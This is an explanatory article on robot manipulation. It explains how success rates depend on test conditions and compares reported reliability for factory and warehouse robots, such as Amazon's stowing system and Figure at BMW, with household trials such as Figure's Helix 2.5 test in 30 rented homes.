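# Robot manipulation in factories and unfamiliar homes: sim-to-real transfer and what success rates mean

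## What do a robot's success rate and a structured setting mean?

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects by a machine, such as grasping, moving, folding or inserting them, as distinct from moving itself around. *Toward Robotic Manipulation* (Mason, 2018) defines it more broadly as "an agent's control of its environment through selective contact", which includes wiping and painting. Factories have used robot arms for this kind of work since the Unimate, the first industrial robot, which by the usual account grew out of a 1956 meeting between George Devol and Joe Engelberger. Household robots that handle objects are newer, and a skill that seems fully developed on a production line can fail in a home kitchen.

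Suppose an arm picks identical cups out of a tray and sets them on a conveyor. The tray is bolted to the bench, and each cup stands in a slot whose position the engineers measured beforehand. Now suppose the same arm, mounted on a wheeled base, has to clear away the cups in a stranger's kitchen. The two jobs sound similar when described, but almost everything else about them is different.

| What can vary | Cups in a fixed tray | Cups in a stranger's kitchen |
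|---|---|---|
| The cups | One model, dry and empty | Mugs, glasses, a child's beaker; some wet, chipped or half full |
| Their position | Upright, in known slots | On the counter, in the sink, upside down, under a plate |
| The surroundings | One bench with nothing else in reach | Counter height, cupboards and clutter that differ from home to home |
| The light | Fixed lamps | Daylight, a dim bulb, glare off a steel sink |
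| People and animals | Outside the cell while the arm moves | In the room, moving things around |
| The destination | One marked spot | Wherever this household puts its dirty cups |

The kitchen column follows a list in *Challenges for Robot Manipulation in Human Environments* (Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara, 2007) of things a robot's maker usually cannot control. The list still applies because houses have not become more uniform since then.

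Mason uses the term "structured environment" for a workplace that engineers have arranged to simplify a task. A structured setting is one where objects, positions, lighting and tasks vary little or vary in known ways. Cups may arrive at odd angles on a moving belt, provided a camera can locate them accurately enough, and a warehouse may stock many different products while its shelves, bins and lamps stay the same. People have done part of the robot's work in advance by shaping the gripper's fingers to fit the cup, installing a feeder that turns every cup the right way up, and placing the lamps to suit the camera. In an unfamiliar home, meaning one from which no training data came, nobody has done this work, and the robot's program has to handle the variation by itself.

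### How engineers make a policy

A robot's policy is the program that takes in camera images and other sensor readings, such as joint angles, and outputs movements. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) writes it as π(a | o, l), the probability of each action a given recent observations o and an instruction l. The policy runs in a loop, and each movement changes the next camera image.

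The oldest way to control a robot arm is to script its motion by hand. An engineer specifies the gripper's path, and the arm repeats it very precisely. According to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, most industrial robots now in service still follow scripted or remotely controlled routines. A script for the tray of cups can be short. To handle loose objects in open space, according to Mason, a robot also needs software that plans a collision-free path, a gripper that can hold many shapes, a method for choosing where to grip, and often another for choosing where to set the object down. All of this depends on knowing fairly exactly where everything is.

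In imitation learning, a robot learns from examples instead of following a script. A person controls the robot from a distance (teleoperation) while a computer records the images and movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the man who devised the test says that someone steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a neural network learns to output the action the person took in each recorded situation. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same scheme with a written command attached to each recording, which lets one network learn many tasks. Videos of people doing chores are far more plentiful than robot recordings, but they lack the robot's motor commands, so a learning system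 has to infer the actions and translate them to the robot's body.

When a policy copies a human operator, small errors can build up. If the gripper drifts a centimetre from where the operator would have put it, the next image may not be in the recordings, and the policy's next move is then a little worse. The network can partly avoid this by outputting a short run of future movements at a time, called an "action chunk", so that there are fewer decisions at which to drift. Kadam and Parsa (2026) report in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that chunking is standard in recent manipulation models.

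Reinforcement learning in principle needs no demonstrations. The designer writes a reward, for instance one point when a cup stands on the conveyor and a small deduction for every second that passes, and the policy tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2019) formally defines the aim as maximising the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. This takes a very large number of attempts, most of them bad. On a real robot they would break cups and wear down gears, so engineers usually run them in a simulator, where attempts are easy to repeat and failures do no damage. They must then get the policy to work on real hardware, commonly by using domain randomisation, which means training across many randomly altered versions of the simulator.

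In the newest approach, engineers pretrain a large network on broad data from many tasks and often many robots, then fine-tune it by training it further on data for the particular task. They may then apply reinforcement learning to the robot's own attempts. Engineers can therefore combine these methods rather than choose between them, and a single policy may be trained on demonstrations, simulated practice and pictures from the web.

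Many such networks are vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines these as systems that take both images and a natural-language instruction and generate the control commands themselves. A language model that only selects "grasp cup" from a list of ready-made skills does not qualify. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, which can to some extent recognize a cup and interpret "left of the sink", and then train it on robot data to output movements. Kawaharazuka and colleagues count Google's RT-1 as an early vision-language-action model, whereas Kadam and Parsa start with its successor, RT-2, because RT-1 was not built on a pretrained vision-language model. Some recent general-purpose systems do not fit the definition. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, introduced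 in October and November 2026, control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code.

Specialised policies trained for one job remain in use alongside the general ones. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) treats this split as the main division in the field. The performance of either kind is usually reported as a single percentage.

### From one trial to a success rate

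A trial is one attempt at a task from a set starting state, judged a success or a failure by a stated rule. The choice of rule can change the result. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup back on the table and tip it over. Two of the three people watching called that a failure and one called it a success. A rule can also be lenient by design. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), a trial counts as a success if the condition holds at any moment, so lifting an object briefly and then dropping it passes, although a household would probably want the object to stay lifted.

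Testers also need a rule for human help. Kress-Gazit and colleagues define the success rate as the percentage of *autonomous* runs that succeed. If an operator nudges a cup into reach halfway through a trial, that is an intervention, and a tester who counts the trial as a success is measuring the robot and the operator together.

Now let c stand for everything in place before the robot moves: the cups, where they are, the light, the room, the wording of the instruction. Even with c held fixed the outcome is partly chance, because many policies sample their actions at random and because fingers never meet a cup in exactly the same way twice. Write p(c) for the policy's probability of success under conditions c, and let D be a distribution over conditions, a statement of how often each c comes up. The success rate is then

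S(D) = E[p(c)], with c drawn from D.

For a short list of conditions, the overall success rate is a weighted average, the sum of each p(c) times the share of trials in which c occurs. The ingredients are standard. Kroemer and colleagues treat a family of tasks, such as opening doors, as a probability distribution over individual doors, and *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) draws environments from a distribution and labels each run 0 or 1.

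An invented example shows how much D matters. Sort all cups into three kinds and fix one policy's chance of success with each.

| Kind of cup | Chance of success, p(c) | Share in the tray | Share in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cup, upright, standing clear | 98% | 95% | 10% |
| Ordinary cup, tipped over or touching another | 50% | 2% | 16% |
| Cup of unfamiliar shape or material | 30% | 3% | 74% |

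For the tray, S = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.95. For the kitchen, S = 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.16 × 0.50 + 0.74 × 0.30 = 0.40. The policy and its skill with each kind of cup are the same in both columns, and only the mixture of cups differs. "This robot succeeds 95% of the time" is therefore incomplete without the test conditions, because the rate depends on both the policy and the conditions.

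The ranking of two policies can also change with the setting. A second policy with success rates of 85%, 80% and 70% on the three kinds of cup would succeed about 84% of the time on the tray and about 73% in the kitchen. It would therefore do worse than the first policy in the factory but much better in the home. Testing on the tray alone would not reveal this, because only three in a hundred cups there are the kind the first policy handles badly.

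A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. The shift doesn't always lower the success rate, since the new conditions may be easier, but a policy tends to do worst in conditions its training data barely covered, and a new home has many of these. Mathematical guarantees can sometimes limit the loss in performance. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) derives guarantees for a robot steering among obstacles that still hold under a second distribution, but only if it lies within a stated distance of the training distribution. Nobody knows how far the conditions in an unfamiliar kitchen are from those in training.

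Testers cannot see p(c) or D, so they run n trials, count k successes and report k/n. That fraction estimates S for whatever D they sampled, which may not be the one they intended. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) explain in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that the trials must not influence one another and the conditions must not drift between trials. Testing into the evening as the daylight fades breaks the second requirement. Stopping once enough runs have succeeded spoils the estimate even if the conditions stay the same, because the sample size then depends on the results. Vincent and colleagues recommend fixing the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run.

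Some testers go further and reuse a fixed list of starting layouts. *CLIFT* (2026) does this for every policy it compares, so that differences in score reflect the policies and not where the objects happened to lie. This works well for comparing two policies, but it makes D a short list chosen by the testers, and a score on that list may not carry over to other layouts. Even with the right D, a handful of trials leaves considerable statistical error.

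### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

People who say that a robot skill "transfers" or "generalises" may mean that it carried over from a simulator to a real robot, from the training location to a new one, or from the trained task to a new one. Gao and colleagues provide notation that distinguishes these meanings. An environment includes a rule for how the world responds to an action and a rule for how the world appears in camera images. A task consists of a distribution of starting states, an instruction and a success rule.

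A real robot and its surroundings behave and look different from their simulated versions. Even if the simulation includes the same cups and tray, real rubber grips differently from simulated rubber, motors respond late, and camera images contain noise and reflections missing from the simulation. These differences are called the reality gap, and sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy trained in simulation and using it on a real robot despite them.

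Moving a robot from the place where it was trained to a new one mostly changes the starting states. Both places are real, the robot is the same, and the instruction is still to clear the cups, but the counter is higher and the mugs are unfamiliar. Some changes, such as the colour of the worktop, affect only what the camera sees, while others, such as the height of the counter, force the arm to move differently.

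A new task changes the instruction, what counts as success, and usually the motion. Tasks can be new to different degrees. Changing "pick up the carrot" to "pick up carrot" requires no new movement, but changing "pick up the bottle" to "rotate the bottle" does. Training a robot to clear cups doesn't directly teach it to pull out a dishwasher rack.

He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, classify transfer slightly differently. They have separate categories for sim-to-real transfer, transfer between tasks, transfer between robot bodies, and learning from human video and the web, but treat new scenes and layouts as something to test within each category. Under either scheme, a robot can succeed at one kind of transfer and fail at another. Suppose a policy trained on a simulated copy of the cup tray works flawlessly on the real tray. The simulator was evidently good enough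 for that tray, but the test included no kitchens, so p(c) for kitchen conditions is still unknown. A policy cloned from teleoperated demonstrations has no reality gap to cross, but it may or may not cope with a new home. A policy trained on cups in a hundred real kitchens might do well in another kitchen and still be unable to handle a shirt.

The gaps are not wholly independent. A network that has learned to ignore random changes of colour and lighting in a simulator might also ignore the colour of a new worktop, and pretraining on web images could help it recognise an unfamiliar mug in any room. These possibilities are a reason to test the robot in the new room, but they can't replace the test result. Rivière and Denain sensibly hold that transfer should not be assumed unless someone has explicitly shown it. When a test changes several things at once, a single success rate also can't identify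 which change lowered performance. He and Xu similarly point out that a headline success rate does not identify the source of an improvement.

The term "zero-shot" causes much of the confusion. It means that the policy received no training data from the test conditions, or in He and Xu's terms, that the budget for adapting to the target was zero. Engineers use it for a simulator-trained policy running on real hardware for the first time, for a household robot in a home it has never entered, and for a robot given an instruction it has never carried out. A policy can be zero-shot in one of these respects and heavily fine-tuned in another, as when a robot works in a new house but handles the same model of cup it practised on for weeks. The term is therefore informative only if the report also states whether the place, the objects or the task was new.

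## How reliable are robots in factories and warehouses, and why?

Most industrial robots are reliable because their tasks require almost no decisions. Rivière and Denain give the examples of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times and a pharmaceutical robot that moves vials between fixed positions. Both follow scripts, and their reliability comes mostly from engineers who make sure that the objects are in the right place. If a vial is missing and no sensor checks for it, the gripper closes on nothing and the arm continues its scripted motion.

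Far fewer industrial robots use cameras or force sensors to locate objects and then choose what to do. Rivière and Denain's survey, from February 2026, covers only these robots and sorts their tasks into five categories. Three describe work that has not left the laboratory ("early research stage", "significant limits in lab" and "validated in lab"), and two describe real use ("pilot deployment" and "production deployment"). Of the five industrial tasks they assessed, only picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility had reached production. The robots that do this can handle some variety, but they also work in places that people have arranged for them.

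### How a work cell removes variation

A work cell is the bounded area where a robot does its job, together with the machines that bring things in and take them away. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Amazon in unusual detail. The robot pushes goods into a "pod", a fabric bookcase whose bins are already crowded and have elastic bands stretched across the front. The engineers could not standardise the goods, because a single warehouse holds more than a million different items and new ones arrive continuously, but they standardised nearly everything else.

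Before the robot handles a paperback, a worker takes the book out of a plastic tote, checks it for damage, and lays it flat on a conveyor so that it will not topple. The worker also sets aside anything the robot is not meant to handle, such as liquids. A person has therefore already done two difficult jobs, separating one object from a jumble and judging its condition. One worker can do this for three robots.

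The conveyor carries the book to a wall of 32 slots, where it waits. Meanwhile, a mobile robot brings a pod to the station, and cameras photograph the pod. Software estimates how much room each bin has, or could have if the stowing robot pushed its contents together. Up to 32 waiting items and up to 52 bins can give more than 1,600 pairings, and the software looks for ones that are likely to work and quick to carry out. A book that fits nowhere stays in its slot until another pod arrives, so the robot rarely has to attempt the hardest case. Amazon had used a similar idea earlier. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes arms that lift parcels from cluttered piles, using a predictor trained on production data to rank the possible picks by their chance of success.

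Once the software has matched the book to a bin, a small robot presses a foam disc onto it and turns it to the right angle. A conveyor then feeds it between the two paddles of the main gripper, so the arm doesn't have to pick it up. Another robot pulls the elastic bands aside. The arm slides a thin aluminium plank into the bin, pushes the other goods over, and ejects the book into the gap using small conveyor belts built into the paddles. If the gap is too narrow, the gripper keeps hold of the book and the system sends it back to the wall. Hudson and colleagues designed the system to handle 80% of the warehouse's items, leaving the rest to people.

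Car plants can go further because they handle few types of part. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a humanoid robot at the company's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, would take metal parts from a container and place them on a fixture inside a contained work cell, where other robots weld them. A fixture is a rigid frame that holds a part in one exact position, so a welding arm can follow a script without having to locate the part. The part only has to be located during loading, which a person has usually done.

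Fences and fixed lamps also make the robot's cell more predictable. Because the fence keeps people out, the arm can move fast, and few things in the cell move unless a machine moves them. The lamps keep the light constant, so a part looks much the same to the camera day and night.

### What Amazon measured

Rivière and Denain's main example of production deployment is Vulcan, Amazon's robot for picking and stowing items in pods, which works in a zone without people. They put reliability in such warehouse deployments at "over 99%, possibly 99.9%", based on interviews with roboticists rather than a count of attempts. Hudson and colleagues report a much lower figure for stowing, based on human annotators' checks of the 100,000 most recent consecutive or near-consecutive attempts in a working warehouse when they wrote their paper.

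| Outcome of the attempt | Share |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly, nothing dropped or damaged | 85.86% |
| Item not stowed, but still in the gripper and available for another try | 9.31% |
| An item fell to the floor | 3.77% |
| Another fault, such as an item hanging out of the bin | 0.82% |
| An item damaged | 0.24% |

This table gives at least three success rates, depending on what counts as a failure. The rate is 86% if the robot must stow the item at the first attempt, 95% if harmless retries are allowed, and 99.8% if only damage counts as a failure. The roboticists may have been using a lenient rule, or describing an easier job, such as lifting boxes out of a container. Without their definition of success, we can't reconcile the two sources, and Amazon's count is much better evidence for stowing.

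The 86% is also an average over easy and hard cases. The robot succeeded 90.7% of the time when it placed an item into space that was already free, which was about four-fifths of attempts, and 66.7% of the time when it first had to sweep other goods aside. If fuller pods had made sweeps necessary in half the attempts and both success rates had stayed the same, the average would have been about 79%.

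Despite this, the robots were nearly as fast as people. In March 2025 they stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for workers on the same floor. At that pace and those failure rates, a robot would drop roughly ten items an hour. A warehouse can accept some drops because someone can pick the items up, but Hudson and colleagues want to cut harmless failures from 9% to about 3%. They write that the business could tolerate damage only at very low levels.

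### What other companies report

Other companies have published less detail, and the figures in the next table are all company claims. They cover five kinds of work. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses a robot to plug high-voltage test connectors into finished battery packs, and Pandaily's *World's First* relays its results. Dyna Robotics, an American start-up, folds napkins and towels with a pair of fixed arms; RoboticsTomorrow's *Dyna Robotics Unveils DYNA-1* (2025) reprints its press release. A French start-up, Gobano, also folds towels, according to *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026). Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, describes parcel sorting in *Scaling Helix* and the BMW work in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. A company called Ultra packs online orders using models from the robotics developer Physical Intelligence (2026).

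| Work | Attempts | Claimed result | Human help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATL: inserting connectors | No count | Over 99% success | No information | Pandaily |
| Dyna: napkins, one 24-hour run | Over 800 | 99.4% success | None | RoboticsTomorrow |
| Dyna: towels for ten clients, three months | Over 200,000 | 99% of towels accepted | No information | Rivière and Denain |
| Gobano: towels, one 18-hour shift | No count | 99.5% success | Robot is meant to correct its own mistakes | DeGeurin |
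| Figure: turning parcels label-down | No count | About 95% correctly turned | No information | Figure |
| Figure: loading sheet metal at BMW | Over 90,000 parts | No rate; the target was over 99% | No count; the target was zero | Figure |
| Ultra: packing orders, one full shift | No count | 96.4% "autonomy" | Remote staff step in | Physical Intelligence |

CATL's claim may be the most impressive, because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. Yicai's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant* adds that the robot comes from Spirit AI, a start-up backed by CATL's founder. The robot supposedly works as fast as an experienced worker but produces three times as much in a day, presumably because it works longer hours. But Monika, in *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing*, traces the news to a press release on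 the messaging service WeChat. Without knowing how many insertions were counted or what happens when a plug misses, it is hard to know how far to trust the "over 99%" figure.

Dyna's napkin run is easier to assess because its conditions are fairly clear. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports that the arms took a cloth napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. It gives the total as more than 850, while SiliconANGLE (2025) gives more than 700 and calls the run an internal test. At 850 napkins in a day, the arms folded one about every 100 seconds, and a 99.4% success rate means about five failures. Dyna puts this pace at 60% of human throughput, which implies that a person folds about one napkin a minute. That seems slow, so the company may have measured the human rate in some other way.

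The towel figure covers far more attempts and paying customers, but it measures something different, the share of finished towels that were accepted. That share would stay at 99% if a worker had refolded some of the bad ones before inspection. Still, Dyna's robots have clearly moved beyond demonstrations. They run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries, according to heise, and Faisal (2026), in *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation*, reports that the restaurant chain Din Tai Fung began rolling them out in August 2026. Gobano's robot reached 68% of a worker's throughput on an even more uniform job, a heap of white towels in an industrial laundry.

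Figure's robot has to find the barcode on each parcel and turn it face down for a scanner. *Scaling Helix* gives headline figures of about 95% correct orientation and 4.05 seconds per parcel, but its detailed results show that these come from different versions of the policy. The version that scored 94.4% took 4.31 seconds. A larger network cut the time to 4.05 seconds, with accuracy "above 92%". Perhaps the more useful finding is that increasing human demonstrations from 10 to 60 hours raised the success rate from 88.2% to 94.4% and cut the handling time by more than a third.

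Rivière and Denain classed parcel sorting as "validated in lab" in February 2026 because they knew of no real deployment. In May, Figure streamed three of its newer robots sorting parcels for 200 hours, taking turns to recharge. heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* gives the total as 249,560 parcels, or one every 2.9 seconds. In an earlier ten-hour contest, an intern had beaten the robot by less than 2%. Speed is evidently no longer much of an obstacle in this task, but reliability is harder to judge. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said there had been no failures, but the robots sometimes dropped parcels or placed them badly, so he must have meant hardware breakdowns. The total doesn't show how many parcels were processed correctly. Figure also held the test at its own headquarters in San Jose, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate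 24-hour sorting in livestream*, rather than in a customer's warehouse.

The BMW project took place on a customer's production line, but it started small. BMW Group had announced a successful trial of the robot at the plant, and in February 2025 Adcock wrote that a "fleet" was doing "end-to-end operations" there. BMW's spokesperson, however, told Fortune that a single robot was practising outside production hours. Soon afterwards, that robot moved into live production, where it did one limited task. Figure says that by the end of the 11-month project its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours, loading three parts at a time to within 5 millimetres.

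In its report on the BMW work, Figure gives 99% reliability and zero interventions per shift only as targets, though people sometimes quote the 99% as a result. Figure does not say how often the robots met either target, but their pace can be estimated from the report. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which over 1,250 hours is one cycle every 150 seconds, whereas BMW required one every 84 seconds. Waiting for the line, testing or stoppages could each explain the difference. The forearm broke down most often, a kind of failure that short trials tend to miss, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

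Ultra is the most open about human help. Its robots pack real orders, and when the policy gets stuck, a remote team takes control and the recording becomes new training data. If the 96.4% is the share of working time without human control, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

### Ten stoppages or one

Suppose a robot performs 1,000 cycles in an eight-hour shift, one about every 29 seconds, and each failure stops it until someone clears the fault. It will stop about ten times per shift if its success rate is 99%, and about once if the rate is 99.9%. If failures are independent, the chance of finishing a shift without a stoppage is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, at the lower rate and 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, at the higher one.

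A factory can often tolerate this because it employs someone nearby to clear faults. If each fault takes two minutes to clear, ten faults take twenty minutes, and one technician could look after ten such robots in less than half a shift. At 95%, each robot would stop fifty times and need 100 minutes of attention, so the same technician could not keep up with even five. SiliconANGLE also notes that errors a few hours into a shift are costly because someone has to troubleshoot while the robot produces nothing. Many lines also keep a small stock of parts between stations so the next machine can keep working while one cell is down.

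Not every failure causes a stoppage, however. Amazon's stowing robot fails to stow an item in about 14% of attempts, but in two-thirds of those cases it keeps hold of the item and sends it back for another try with no human help. Undetected failures are more serious. Hudson and colleagues found that items often fell because the robot had not detected that the bin lacked space or that the item was only partly inside. On a car line, an undetected error could be worse than a stoppage, since the welding robots might weld a misplaced part into the body unless something catches the error first. BMW's required cycle of 84 seconds allows about 430 cycles in a ten-hour shift, so even a robot that met Figure's 99% target could load parts wrongly about four times a shift.

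Even if a robot achieved the same success rate in a home, its failures would be more of a nuisance because a household has no technician on duty.

### Jobs that remain hard in industry

Whether a job is industrial or domestic does not determine whether a robot can do it. Connecting the cables inside a desktop computer, for example, is an industrial job, but Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted all of it. The nearest result they cite is a system that inserted four kinds of rigid connector into easy-to-reach ports with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. Inside the case, the robot would have to route flexible cables through narrow gaps that its cameras can barely see. They rate the task as having "significant limits in lab".

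Furniture assembly is further off, at an "early research stage". The best demonstration they found was a robot at Berkeley that held the planks of a simple shelf in place while a person drove all the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for the gripper.

Precision alone may be less of a barrier than it once seemed. The man who devised a set of challenge tasks for household robots told Scientific American that he had expected turning a key to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did it using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations. But Rivière and Denain point out that the company did not show the skill transferring to other locks, and that its robots' success rate across the challenge tasks averaged only about 52%. They argue that a purpose-built machine would do better on a single lock that never changes.

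Variation can also make robots unreliable in workplaces. Construction sites change from day to day and nobody can build them around a robot, and Rivière and Denain consider autonomy much harder there than in warehouses. Folding laundry is a household chore, but robots now do it commercially where the laundry consists of thousands of similar towels. Dyna has not shown that its robots can also fold the mixed contents of a family's laundry basket.

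## How often do robots succeed in homes they have never seen?

In 2026 two American companies reported how often their robots finished chores in unfamiliar homes. Figure's humanoid completed 56% of its trials, and a wheeled robot from a start-up called Sunday completed 99.1%. But the jobs were very different. Figure's robot might have to put away 15 toys in a single trial, while Sunday's had to fold one garment. Each company ran and scored its own test.

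### Early trials in homes

Researchers ran the first systematic home trials in 2023 and 2024, mostly with the Stretch, a slim wheeled robot with one arm. In the HomeRobot challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a robot had to find a named object in an apartment and carry it to a named surface. Researchers at New York University led three projects: Dobb-E, which learned short household tasks from a few minutes of demonstrations; OK-Robot, which combined ready-made vision models to move objects around; and Robot Utility Models, which trained a separate policy for each of five simple tasks.

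| Project | Places | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomeRobot (2023) | One real test apartment | Find an object and carry it to a surface | 20% for the organisers' own system |
| Dobb-E (2023) | 10 homes | 109 short tasks, such as opening a door | 81% |
| OK-Robot (2024) | 10 homes | Pick up a named object and drop it at a named place | 58.5%, or 82.4% in uncluttered rooms |
| Robot Utility Models (2024) | 25 new environments | Open doors, open drawers, pick up napkins, pick up bags, right fallen objects | 90% |

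Dobb-E's developers recorded demonstrations of each task in the home where the robot then performed it, so the homes were not strictly unfamiliar, and its 81% success rate measures how well a robot can learn a task on site. OK-Robot needed a scan of the rooms but no demonstrations. The 90% for Robot Utility Models includes retries, made when a separate vision-language model classified an attempt as failed based on the camera image.

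Most of these tasks took only one or two movements. Later systems, beginning with Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) and its successors, have surpassed the earlier ones by doing longer jobs. Success rates have not risen steadily over the same period, because developers moved on to harder chores, and making two beds out of three is a greater achievement than opening a drawer 90% of the time.

### Figure's test in 30 rented homes

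On 17 September 2026 Figure introduced Helix 2.5, a neural network for its humanoid robot Figure 03. Adcock (2026) wrote on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training". The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark reported in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that people had long criticised Figure's demonstrations for always taking place in a well-lit show home. The previous model, Helix 02, had learned from data collected in the place where it would work.

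Figure had trained the robot to make beds, fold towels and tidy toys in other places, but the 30 test homes and the objects in them were new to it. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a Korean account, describes the set-up in the most detail. Engineers fine-tuned one pretrained base model into a separate policy for each of the three chores. They used one fixed checkpoint, or saved version, of each policy in all 30 homes, and did not choose it using the test results. Picking the best of several versions after seeing their scores would have inflated the success rate.

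The robot worked with the sofa, bed and folding surface already in each home. Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding separately, and used an AI model and then human reviewers to check that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores. Before each trial, people scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, put the towels down without straightening them, and messed up the bed. They reset the rooms the same way for every policy they compared.

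A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore in time. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Figure ran each chore 140 times, then another 140 times with a control policy that had the same training for the chore but none of the broad pretraining.

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Helix 2.5 | Control without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
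| Making a bed | Two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the top of the bed, duvet flat | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
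| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Under the strict scoring rules, a robot that put away 14 toys and missed the last one got no credit, which probably explains some of the low score for tidying. A household might be fairly happy with that result, but less happy with a half-made bed. Figure says the robot succeeded at least once in every home. However, with 140 trials of each chore across 30 homes, the robot attempted each chore fewer than five times per home on average, too few to tell whether some homes were much harder than others.

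智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot failed to grasp the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. The videos also show it walking round beds to reach the far side. It spent more than five minutes on four towels, which is slow but well within the limit. In the toy video, a person handed it the basket. This may have been part of the set-up, but a robot working alone would have to fetch the basket itself.

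Rented homes are also easier in some respects than lived-in ones. The writer at 极客公园 thought the footage still resembled 30 well-lit show homes. Furniture, floors and bed heights varied, and Figure could not bolt anything down as a factory would. But a family's bedroom may also have laundry on the bed, a pet under the duvet or someone rushing the robot. The 56% is therefore good evidence of how the robot handles new rooms and objects, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in daily life with a household.

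### What the control experiment shows

Helix 2.5 learned from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. Koetsier (2026) explains in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure pays people to film themselves doing chores. To find out how much these recordings helped, engineers trained the control policies from random starting weights, changing only the pretraining and keeping the same chore data, network design and training settings.

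By the counts in Figure's chart, pretraining multiplied the number of successes by 6.8, somewhat more than the sixfold gain in the headlines. Figure's text gives the control's success rate as 9%, but the counts work out at 8.3%, which the chart rounds to 8%. The gain was large for each of the three chores, so it does not depend on a single task. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the people judging the trials did not know which policy was running.

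The control was weak, however, because it had no pretraining at all, not even the usual pretraining on images and text that Figure had used for Helix 02. Helix 2.5 was pretrained only on Index, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. The experiment therefore shows that Index is much better than no pretraining. A control built on an ordinary vision-language model would have shown how much Index improves on the usual pretraining.

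Figure also says that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, so it is unlikely that the company built Index around its own test. But 1.90% can still be a lot of practice. Figure reports that Index gains about 35 minutes of recordings every second, which is roughly 50,000 hours a day, and 1.90% of that is more than 900 hours. By comparison, Figure used 60 hours of demonstrations for its best parcel-sorting results. The robot may have been trained on recordings of a great many people folding towels before it was fine-tuned for that chore, although the actual share could be well below 1.90%.

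A comparison with Helix 02 gives some idea of how much unfamiliar homes affect performance. Figure trained a Helix 02 policy for the same work on data from its test site. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much chore data, and it was tested in 30 new homes rather than one familiar site. Figure describes this as halving the cost of teaching a behaviour and widening its range thirtyfold. "Thirtyfold" reflects only the number of homes in the test, so it does not measure how far the skill extends.

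### Does more human data help?

Figure also tested the effect of training on more Index data. It trained four models of the same size on four sets of Index data, each twice as large as the one before and including all of it. Engineers fine-tuned every model on the same chore data, then measured its error in predicting the robot's next action on data it had not trained on. This error, or "loss", fell smoothly with every doubling of Index data.

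The error fell so regularly that Figure could use the three smaller models to predict the largest one's error before training it. The prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in error between the smallest and largest models. The company calls this the first scaling law for transfer from humans to a humanoid robot. A scaling law here is a formula that relates the amount of human data to the robot model's performance. Language-model developers have used similar formulas for years to decide how much to spend on training.

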